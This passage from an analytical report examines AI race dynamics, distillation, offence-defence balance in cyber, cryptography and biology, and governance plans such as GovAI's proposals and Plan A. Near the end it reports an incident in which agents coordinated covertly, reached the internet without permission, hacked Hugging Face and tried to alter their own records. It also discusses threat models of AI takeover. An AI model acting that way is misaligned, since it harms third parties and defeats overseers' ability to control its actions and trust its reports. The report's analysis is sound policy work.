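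All of these comparisons use models that their developers have released or let outsiders test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and a Chinese company releases its own at once, a measured gap of three months means an actual gap of six. Chinese companies may hold models back too, in which case the error is smaller. The gap between the companies' internal models matters most for an intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model for research before anyone outside knows it exists.

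The gap also overstates how far ahead any single company is, because the closest rival to a leading American company is usually another American company with its own closed model.

### Distillation

Distillation is one way followers keep up. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to give similar answers. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer can collect that too. Companies often do this with their own models, to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. A competitor can do the same through an ordinary customer account, without obtaining the stronger model's weights.

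In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, three American agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say the companies broke the American developers' terms of use by going through resellers and proxy services that hid their identity. They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

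China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use. It accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Both governments could be right, since distillation could be normal practice even if these Chinese companies disguised themselves to do it.

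It is hard to tell how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion copied tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total. But worked examples of difficult reasoning teach a model far more per token than ordinary web pages do. A company that distils still needs chips, a good model to start from, and access to the model it wants to copy. A leader that stopped selling access to its best model would therefore make copying harder, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its next one.

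### What a lag in months amounts to

The importance of a lead of a few months depends on how much progress happens in that time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that superintelligence has no threshold that makes a country supreme for crossing it a week before its rivals. The leader's advantage depends on the gap in capability, which is the length of the lead multiplied by the pace of progress.

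On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, about level with OpenAI's eight-month-old GPT-5, and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. OpenAI therefore gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or about 345 in six. The table shows what a six-month lag would mean at that pace and at faster ones.

| Pace of progress | Six-month lag, measured in progress at the 2026 pace | Follower's success rate on tasks the leader solves half the time |
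|---|---|---|
| As in early 2026 | 6 months | 13% |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 2% |
| Ten times as fast | 5 years | Under one in 100 million |

The last success rate is extrapolated far beyond any test, so it means only that the follower would have no realistic chance on the leader's hardest tasks. If progress ran ten times as fast, the follower would have to cut its lag from six months to 18 days to keep the capability gap as small as it was in early 2026.

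A gap this wide might not last. Suppose the leader's research runs ten times as fast for one year and then returns to its old pace, and the follower goes through the same stages six months later. At the start, the leader is ahead by six months of ordinary progress. Six months later it is ahead by five years of ordinary progress, and it stays that far ahead for another six months. By month 18 the gap is back to six months. The leader would have to turn its advantage into something permanent before then.

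The lag could also shrink if AI made followers faster. Suppose a follower now needs one month to work out what the leader did, two to prepare its data and three to train a model. If AI did everything except the training ten times as fast, the lag would fall from six months to 3.3. A leader progressing at ten times today's pace would still make almost three years of ordinary progress in that time. But to move that fast, the leader would have to shorten its own training runs, and a follower that learned how could do the same, reducing the lag further.

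Kokotajlo argued that spies would have nobody left to recruit, and he thinks stealing secrets electronically would also become much harder for anyone further behind in the intelligence explosion. In the discussion of Forethought's analysis, he concluded that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

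### Whether the lag is shrinking

Progress has already sped up somewhat, so recent lags offer an early test of how faster progress affects leads. METR reported that scores for models from all developers had risen 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open models rose from about three months to four. Four months of progress at the new pace equals 5.6 months at the old one, so the gap in capability nearly doubled.

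The cyber results point the other way. The middle of UK AISI's range for the gap fell from 8 months to 5.5. At 1.4 times the old pace, 5.5 months brings as much progress as 7.7 months did before, so the gap in capability hardly changed. Neither comparison is precise, because the general rate of progress may not apply to hacking and a single strong release can move an average by a month.

A better test came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever measured. In July, AISI warned that open models might not repeat those jumps as quickly as they had earlier ones. In September, about five months after the jumps, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks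 by itself. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, but that didn't keep its abilities from spreading, although other companies were by then selling models with similar skills.

So far, followers seem to take roughly as long to cover a large jump as a small one. If that continued while AI took over more of the research, the leader's advantage would grow as progress sped up, but not if lags fell to weeks. The comparison would be more informative if evaluators could also date the companies' internal models and see how the lag changed when every leading company kept its best model private.

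### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Even five years' worth of extra progress wouldn't give a country control over a rival that could still destroy its cities. According to Lawfare, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives human-level AI; if it doesn't survive, the danger is grave whoever wins, because threatened states will take great risks to keep their weapons usable.

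A disarming attack would have to be almost perfect. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the stakes unchanged. Against 600 warheads, roughly China's arsenal in 2025, such a strike would leave 30. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 600, the attacker would need a 99.98% chance of stopping each one, assuming that failures to stop them were independent. Those failures wouldn't be independent, because a single submarine that escaped detection would still have all its missiles.

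Aschenbrenner expects AI to make such an attack possible. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* acknowledges that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" that overrode an enemy's cyber defences and disabled its command systems. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects the country that develops human-level AI to gain some military advantage. But a rival that saw the danger could build more missiles, hide them better, or threaten to sabotage the leader's AI project before it made such an attack possible. Most of these measures use existing technology, but they take years, and a very fast intelligence explosion might not leave enough time.

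Nuclear deterrence has limits even when it works. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that it doesn't end coercion, and no government is likely to start a nuclear war because a rival's economy is growing faster. A leading country could therefore outgrow a nuclear power, take over its export markets and claim most of the resources in space, even if both kept all their warheads. The slower-growing country would keep its independence but could lose most of its influence.

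Outsiders may never learn whether deterrence still holds. A government that had found a way to track every enemy submarine would keep it secret, because the rival would change tactics if it found out. The government also could not rehearse the whole attack, so it would have to rely on its AI's prediction that the plan would work the first time against every weapon at once.

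## Does protection keep pace with destruction?

Deterrence does little against an anonymous hacker or a cult that hopes to end the world, so people also need defences that stop attacks. AI can help both to build those defences and to plan the attacks.

### When more investment helps the defender

Political scientists first used the offence-defence balance, which compares the cost of doing harm with the cost of preventing it, to study wars over territory. If a state has to spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out other possible measures, such as how much damage an attack does or how much influence the threat of one brings. People who use different measures can disagree about which side a weapon favours, even if they agree on all the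 facts about it.

Using a single ratio also means assuming that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe dropped that assumption in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) and examined what happens when both sides increase their investment together. In two simple models, these increases favor the attacker at first and the defender later.

In one model of an invasion, a border has ten crossings, only one division fits at each, and the attacker loses twice as many troops at a crossing as the defender has there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has two divisions, the defender has a fifth of a division at every crossing. The attacker sends a full division to each of two crossings, loses two-fifths of a division at each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five divisions, the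 defender has half a division at every crossing, and none of the attacker's troops get through.

The other model is of software flaws. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* at random and the defender finds *D*. On average, the attacker will know of *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) flaws that the defender has missed. The table uses *N* = 100.

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
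|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools make matters worse for the defender until each side finds half the flaws, because up to then the two sides mostly find different ones. After that, the defender has found so many that few remain known only to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders. But the model leaves out new flaws, which AI could add by writing a lot of new code, and it is built on the assumption that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it.

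More investment doesn't always end up helping the defender. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, on average two missiles out of ten get through, or 200 out of a thousand. Interceptors can't form a solid wall around the ship because they would get in one another's way. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a similar problem in computer security. In its model, an attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and weakens the defender's AI, and the weakening grows as the defender relies more on AI. This matters less if the defender can remove all the flaws an attacker could exploit.

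Some writers doubt that the balance between attack and defence could ever move very far. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, an essay on LessWrong, compares the worry that attack will outpace defence to predictions that the world was about to run out of oil. High oil prices led to investment in new sources of supply, and frequent attacks might likewise lead to investment in new defences. Others point out that death rates in war show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons illustrate this, since no city has a reliable defence against them, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945.

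### Building the protection first

Bostrom proposes speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he calls differential technological development. He expects most possible technologies to arrive eventually if research continues, but the order in which they arrive can still be decisive. A city that installs good air filters in 2030 has them ready if someone releases an engineered virus in 2035, but if the dates are reversed, people go five years without that protection.

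Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a related programme in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The programme, which he calls defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, would speed up technologies that make defence easier and that people can use without a central authority, such as air filters, secure software and tools for checking claims online. Buterin argues that places where defence is easy, such as the Swiss mountains, tend to stay free. He fears both the technologies themselves and a world government that decides which ones to allow. If d/acc worked, people could be protected without universal surveillance.

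Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Such a cut would require much of the global coordination that d/acc is meant to avoid.

Many technologies serve attack and defence equally well, which is a difficulty for both proposals. A program that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts, warns that developing AI for defence may speed up attacks too. Attackers may also have the easier job. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that exploiting one weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending everything.

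The objection is weaker for technologies that are hard to use for harm, such as air filters and backup copies of hospital records. When a technology is useful for both attack and defense, defenders need to have it before attackers do.

### Proofs for software

Until recently, defenders had little hope of finding every flaw in a large program. Testing can show that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program can't go wrong in a specified way on any input the proof covers.

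Such proofs used to take far too much work for most software. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about one person-year for every 435 lines of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. The project produced 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

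No person could read so much AI-written proof, but Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, trusted program checks each proof instead. The program rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense.

The two projects are not directly comparable, because the seL4 team proved that its code met a complete specification, while Claude proved narrower properties. For example, it proved that test programs built from one library can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. A proof also doesn't protect against dangers outside its specification, such as an employee who gives a password to a thief. Even so, hardly anyone would have paid experts to verify 123 libraries by hand. Claude's project is the best evidence so far that AI could bring some software to the last row of the table above, where no flaws of a given kind remain.

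### An attack and a defence from the same research

Cryptography shows how closely attack and defence can be connected. Public-key encryption lets two strangers set up a secret connection over the internet. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that they are hard. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) warns that AI might break this encryption by finding better mathematical methods.

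A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, so governments have been introducing replacements. Several of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Structured lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption faster than it is with unstructured lattices, but these patterns may also help an attacker.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that Claude had found about structured and unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a new quantum attack on some structured lattices. Other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and Anthropic found no better attack on those.

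The new attack doesn't break the current American standards, which use structured lattices. Breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The attack matters because it shows that enlarging the lattices in a certain way would add much less security than cryptographers had thought. The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not enough to threaten real systems. It still recommends moving to the American standards, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far less effort. It also recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme.

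An earlier project had a similar result. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a new method for digital signatures. The weakness affected no production systems. Defenders are much better off learning of such a weakness before millions of devices depend on the method.

### Whether to restrict the research

Some discoveries do concern encryption that people already use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new standards. They had told the US government about them, limited access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

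*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The companies reportedly hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had disputed accounts that it asked for a pause.

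The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser 2026). People trust a code because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on her interest in the company.

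Two companies separately made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, which supports her view that others will make them too. If they do, a pause would leave defenders ignorant without keeping attackers ignorant for long. Fear of theft is a better reason to guard the results than to stop looking for them. Secrecy can't last forever, so its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

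### What a head start buys

Suppose defenders learn of a flaw six months before attackers do, and the share of systems without the repair halves every two months. Half are unrepaired after two months, a quarter after four and 12.5% after six, when attackers learn of the flaw. Every system would be exposed at first if attackers learned of it on the same day as defenders, and about 1.6% would be if they learned of it a year later.

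Real organisations move at different speeds. Suppose instead that 80% of systems belong to quick organisations, whose share of systems still exposed halves every month, and 20% to slow ones, whose share halves every year.

| Head start | Exposed if everyone moves at the same speed | Exposed if a fifth are slow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 38% |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 15% |
| 1 year | 1.6% | 10% |
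| 2 years | 0.02% | 5% |

When some organisations are quick and others slow, the first repairs go faster, but almost all the systems still exposed after a year belong to the slow ones. Making the slow organisations twice as fast would cut the share still exposed from 10% to 5%, while speeding up the quick ones by the same factor would barely change it.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains why some organisations' defences lag. Large technology companies pay for the best defences, and their customers benefit from some of that spending. But many customers also run software they wrote themselves, which nobody else will repair. A small water company may have one engineer and a decades-old control system. An attack that needs to breach only one such company can succeed even when nearly everyone else is safe.

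Even those who discover a weakness can't repair everything at once. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the new encryption over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. An update also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, because the eavesdropper can keep them until someone finds a way to decrypt them.

### Biology

Biology is harder for defenders, although the evidence on how much AI helps attackers is mixed. In 2025, *Virology Capabilities Test* compared AI models with expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% correctly, while the experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. In Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Opus 4 the same year, people who planned a simulated biological attack with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people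 who had only the internet.

A randomised trial of practical work gave a different result. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could have been due to chance. So in mid-2025, AI seemed to improve people's knowledge and plans more than their practical laboratory skill. Far more capable models have come out since, and the trial is weak evidence of how much AI would help someone who already had laboratory training.

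AI has also exposed gaps in defences and helped to close them. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins on a computer so that some screening software missed them. They warned the suppliers before publishing. After an update, the software caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is a head start of the kind described above, and it has the same limit, since better software doesn't help if a supplier doesn't screen orders.

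On treatments, Swanson and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a team of AI agents had designed 92 small antibody-like proteins against the virus that causes Covid-19. Two of them bound well to recent variants in laboratory tests. This is a useful start, but still a long way from a medicine for patients.

Most of the delay in protecting people with a new vaccine comes after the design stage. In January 2020, Moderna chose the design of its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved about two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months after Moderna chose the design, once trials were done and while factories were still increasing production. At the end of 2021, fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

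Attackers also have to do physical work, which is probably one reason so few novices succeeded in the trial. But a contagious pathogen copies itself once it is released, while vaccine doses have to be manufactured. International health organisations have set a target of developing a new vaccine within 100 days. In that time, an outbreak that doubles every five days would grow from ten cases to about ten million if nothing else slowed the spread. If the outbreak were detected a month earlier, the response would begin with about one sixty-fourth as many cases, so AI that spots new diseases could be more useful than AI that designs vaccines slightly faster.

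Better AI may not be enough for defenders, either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable model may struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may add to their advantage. Air filters, protective masks and other defences that don't depend on identifying the pathogen avoid much of this problem because factories can make them in advance, but someone has to pay for them before an outbreak has shown they are needed.

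### No single balance

The effect of AI therefore depends on the kind of attack:

| Field | Likely effect if both sides get better AI | What slows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Helps attackers at first, and defenders later if they can find or rule out nearly all flaws | Installing repairs on neglected systems |
| Encryption | Exposes weak schemes and adds confidence in those that survive | Replacing old schemes everywhere |
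| Pathogens | Probably helps attackers until broad defences are in place | Trials, factories and delivery |

The entry for pathogens is the least certain, because few experiments have been done, and they tested models that are now out of date. The difference between software and biology is better supported. A developer can send a repair to a billion phones in a day, but distributing a billion masks takes much longer.

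Good defences against one kind of attack don't make up for poor defences against another. If nine kinds of attack each carried a 0.01% risk of existential catastrophe per century and a tenth carried 5%, the total risk would be about 5.1%. Perfect defences against the first nine would remove less than a fiftieth of that total. Anyone who expects superintelligence to end the period of vulnerability therefore has to show that it could protect people against the most dangerous kind of attack, not just the average one.

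An intelligence explosion could widen the differences between fields. In the software example, if the number of flaws each side could find doubled every year, going from 10 to 90 would take just over three years. If it doubled every month, the dangerous middle of the table would pass in about three months. Vaccine trials and factories would lag behind unless robots and drug-testing methods improved too, so the tools for designing a pathogen could improve years before the means of stopping one.

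## Can decisions made now survive the transition?

Masks, air filters and DNA screening protect people only if they are in place before an attack. Preparing for superintelligence in the same way makes sense only if decisions made now would still have effects after it arrives. Some writers think they wouldn't, because technology follows its own course, because superintelligence would override any earlier rules, or because an aligned superintelligence would solve the remaining problems better than people can.

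### Technology on a fixed course

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream that runs into a valley and reaches the floor despite any barriers people put in its way. Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society that had developed separately for over 10,000 years but had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army.

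Countries have held back some technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but point out that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. AI that replaces workers would bring an advantage quickly, so they expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind.

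This is a reasonable argument that the technology will exist eventually, but it is much weaker on when it will arrive and who will control it. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation may be possible, and a few years' delay could greatly change how dangerous the transition is. Their Mexican example also weakens their case. The Aztecs and the Spanish had a lot in common, but the Spanish already had steel, guns and ocean-going ships. They conquered Mexico with the help of local allies and smallpox, and ruled it for three hundred years.

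Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, thinks people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. The founders of Mechanize also have a business interest in their conclusion, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

### Rules that nobody could enforce

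Even if people can steer technology now, their rules might not last. A law works because courts and police are stronger than whoever breaks it, so a company with the world's only superintelligence would have little to fear from a fine. Alan Chan and his co-authors, in their September 2026 paper for GovAI, say that the checks states, companies and branches of government place on one another also work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outperform everyone else.

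There is good reason not to rely on future punishment to enforce decisions made now, but some decisions don't need it. If governments agreed in 2027 to spread chip factories across several countries, the factories would still be there during the transition, even if everyone had stopped obeying the agreement.

The remaining argument is that only alignment matters now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and other preparations would be wasted, while an aligned one could write better treaties and design better vaccines than people can. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought accept this for some problems. For example, spending more on searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster. They reject it for problems that arrive before AI can help, opportunities that disappear before then, and choices that determine who gets AI's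 help and when.

### What can't be left until later

Someone could use AI to seize power before superintelligence arrives. Suppose AI able to replace a country's soldiers and officials arrives in 2029, and superintelligence in 2031. A ruler who replaced them with AI during those two years would control the superintelligence when it came, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. Safeguards on military AI would therefore have to work by 2029, because even good advice from superintelligence in 2031 would come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover is easier with help from people who are already powerful.

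Other opportunities close because institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so whoever is in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends. There might be very little time to draft rules in between. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

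An agreement to share power has to be made while nobody knows who will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all the resources.

Suppose both governments think the US has an 80% chance of winning, and that the winner could take everything. Suppose also that each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so a quarter of the resources is worth half as much as all of them.

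| Country | Value of racing | Value of an agreed 80–20 split | Value if the US wins and takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 |
| China | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |

Both governments would gain by agreeing before the race, but if the US won, it would gain by breaking its promise. Even before anyone won, the US would refuse this split once it thought its chance of winning was above 89%. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If each government gave itself an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64% of the resources, and no split could satisfy both.

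Even if the two countries sign a treaty in time, something has to hold the winner to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could eventually do this, for example if each country could verify that the other's military AI would obey the treaty, or if both trusted a separate AI to enforce it. The two countries would have to build and inspect such a system before either had won.

Governments can also influence how soon they get help from advanced AI. In 2025, American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. If approving a new model took 18 months and AI progress became ten times as fast, officials would be using AI that was 15 years out of date, measured at today's pace of progress. Cutting approval to two months would reduce the gap to 20 months.

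How AI behaves matters as much as when officials get access to it. An AI adviser could flatter a president or challenge bad ideas. Its developers have to decide what it should do if a president gives an order that may violate the constitution, and how sure it must be before refusing. The decisions they make for today's models could set the standard for much more powerful ones.

### Preparing to watch and slow AI research

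GovAI's paper recommends that governments obtain information about automated AI research, develop ways to slow it, and prepare society for its effects. Governments would create the necessary powers in advance and use them as evidence came in. If the returns to research stayed at the levels estimated from past data and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A parliament that started drafting a law only when this acceleration began might well finish too late.

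Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. The spending breakdown would help outsiders estimate *r*, which determines whether progress accelerates. Independent auditors might also work inside the companies, as American nuclear regulators' inspectors do at power stations.

To slow research, governments could demand certain safety measures before it continued, prepare to pause particular work in data centres, or set what GovAI's summary calls a speed limit on capabilities. Suppose the limit allowed a company to make no more than six months' worth of progress, at today's pace, in any three months. A company whose research ran ten times as fast would reach the limit in 18 days and then have about ten weeks to test its models before it could improve them again. The rule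 would depend on accurate measurements, since a company could evade it by hiding its best model.

GovAI also suggests doing some of the research on isolated networks. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its agents that were supposed to be taking hacking tests separately coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

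The preparations for society include emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control over AI, and better medicines against engineered diseases. GovAI also wants government AI to follow the law, and citizens to have AI that helps them detect and challenge abuses. These measures would take effect even if nobody managed to slow AI research.

The main objection is that someone could abuse the power to slow research. GovAI warns that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. If that company's AI then improved itself quickly, the rules would have helped to concentrate power, which they were meant to prevent. Governments could reduce the danger by requiring independent approval for each pause and publishing the reasons. Foreign rivals are harder to deal with, since one country's limit on the pace of research wouldn't bind them. GovAI recommends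 developing ways to verify an international agreement, but doesn't specify its terms.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes detailed terms in a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends rather than predicts. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group accepts that superintelligence is coming but wants to slow it down until the world is ready. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, said they give the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, he cites a risk of total catastrophe of about 15%.

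In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race. They locate nearly all the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that both countries can inspect, and require companies to publish their AI research. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. AI reaches the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and both countries then hold it there while vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment. They build superintelligence around 2040.

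GovAI's programme would give governments information and ways to slow AI development, but these would make no difference if governments chose not to use them. Plan A would change who has the chips and the knowledge, so that nobody could easily race ahead in secret. It would therefore depend less on good decisions later, but it would need a far-reaching agreement between rivals at the start, whereas one country could begin GovAI's programme by itself.

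Under the agreement, the US would put nearly all its data centres somewhere China could destroy them, such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other. If either side secretly began an intelligence explosion, the other could destroy its computing power, though it would expect to lose its own in return.

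This threat is necessary because Plan A lets companies keep adding chips while it holds back software. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the extra chips to fuel piled up near a fire. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033 and about 14 hours if it did so in 2040.

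Davidson doubts that either country would carry out its threat in time. Fear of retaliation, which makes nuclear deterrence work, might also stop China from destroying American data centres even after the US had cheated. In the 2040 scenario, the US has 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. If they destroyed each other's data centres, they would fall back on chips in storage, of which the US has 80% and China 8%. China would go from more than half as much computing power as the US to a tenth as much. Both would also have to lose the factories and robots that could quickly rebuild the data centres, and those factories and robots would by then make up most of the physical economy.

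Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without waiting for human approval. But a false alarm would then destroy much of the world economy. He leans towards first stopping the growth in chips instead, and improving AI slowly through software. If that proved unsafe, governments could allow more chips, which would be much easier than persuading anyone to destroy data centres they had already built. He is still sympathetic to the plan because he thinks AI will have to slow down at some point.

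Secret projects are another weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges that it is substantially uncertain about such projects and that its members' intuitions differ. According to Forethought, the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, a job that now needs 100,000 chips would need about two. Plan A would slow some of this progress, but a secret project could read the research that everyone else had to publish.

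*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could misuse the plan's monitoring, which would give them physical access to nearly everything people did with AI. Uses with guaranteed privacy would be limited to a millionth of the computing power allowed for other uses. The paper also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. When a Chinese company makes a risky breakthrough in the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping yell at and threaten each other until they agree on a ban.

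In a reply, the plan's defenders accept that much more private use would be possible, but argue that surveillance would be worse if a few companies controlled the best AI and kept their research secret. That may be true, but they don't explain what would stop two governments from keeping the monitoring and dropping the privacy protections.

### The Baruch Plan and the non-proliferation treaty

The US tried to make lasting rules for a powerful new technology in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and inspect every country, and the US would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan to ban the weapons first.

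Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that there were more than enough causes for the Baruch Plan's failure. The United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and the American government had given up hope by mid-1946. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the haggling dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

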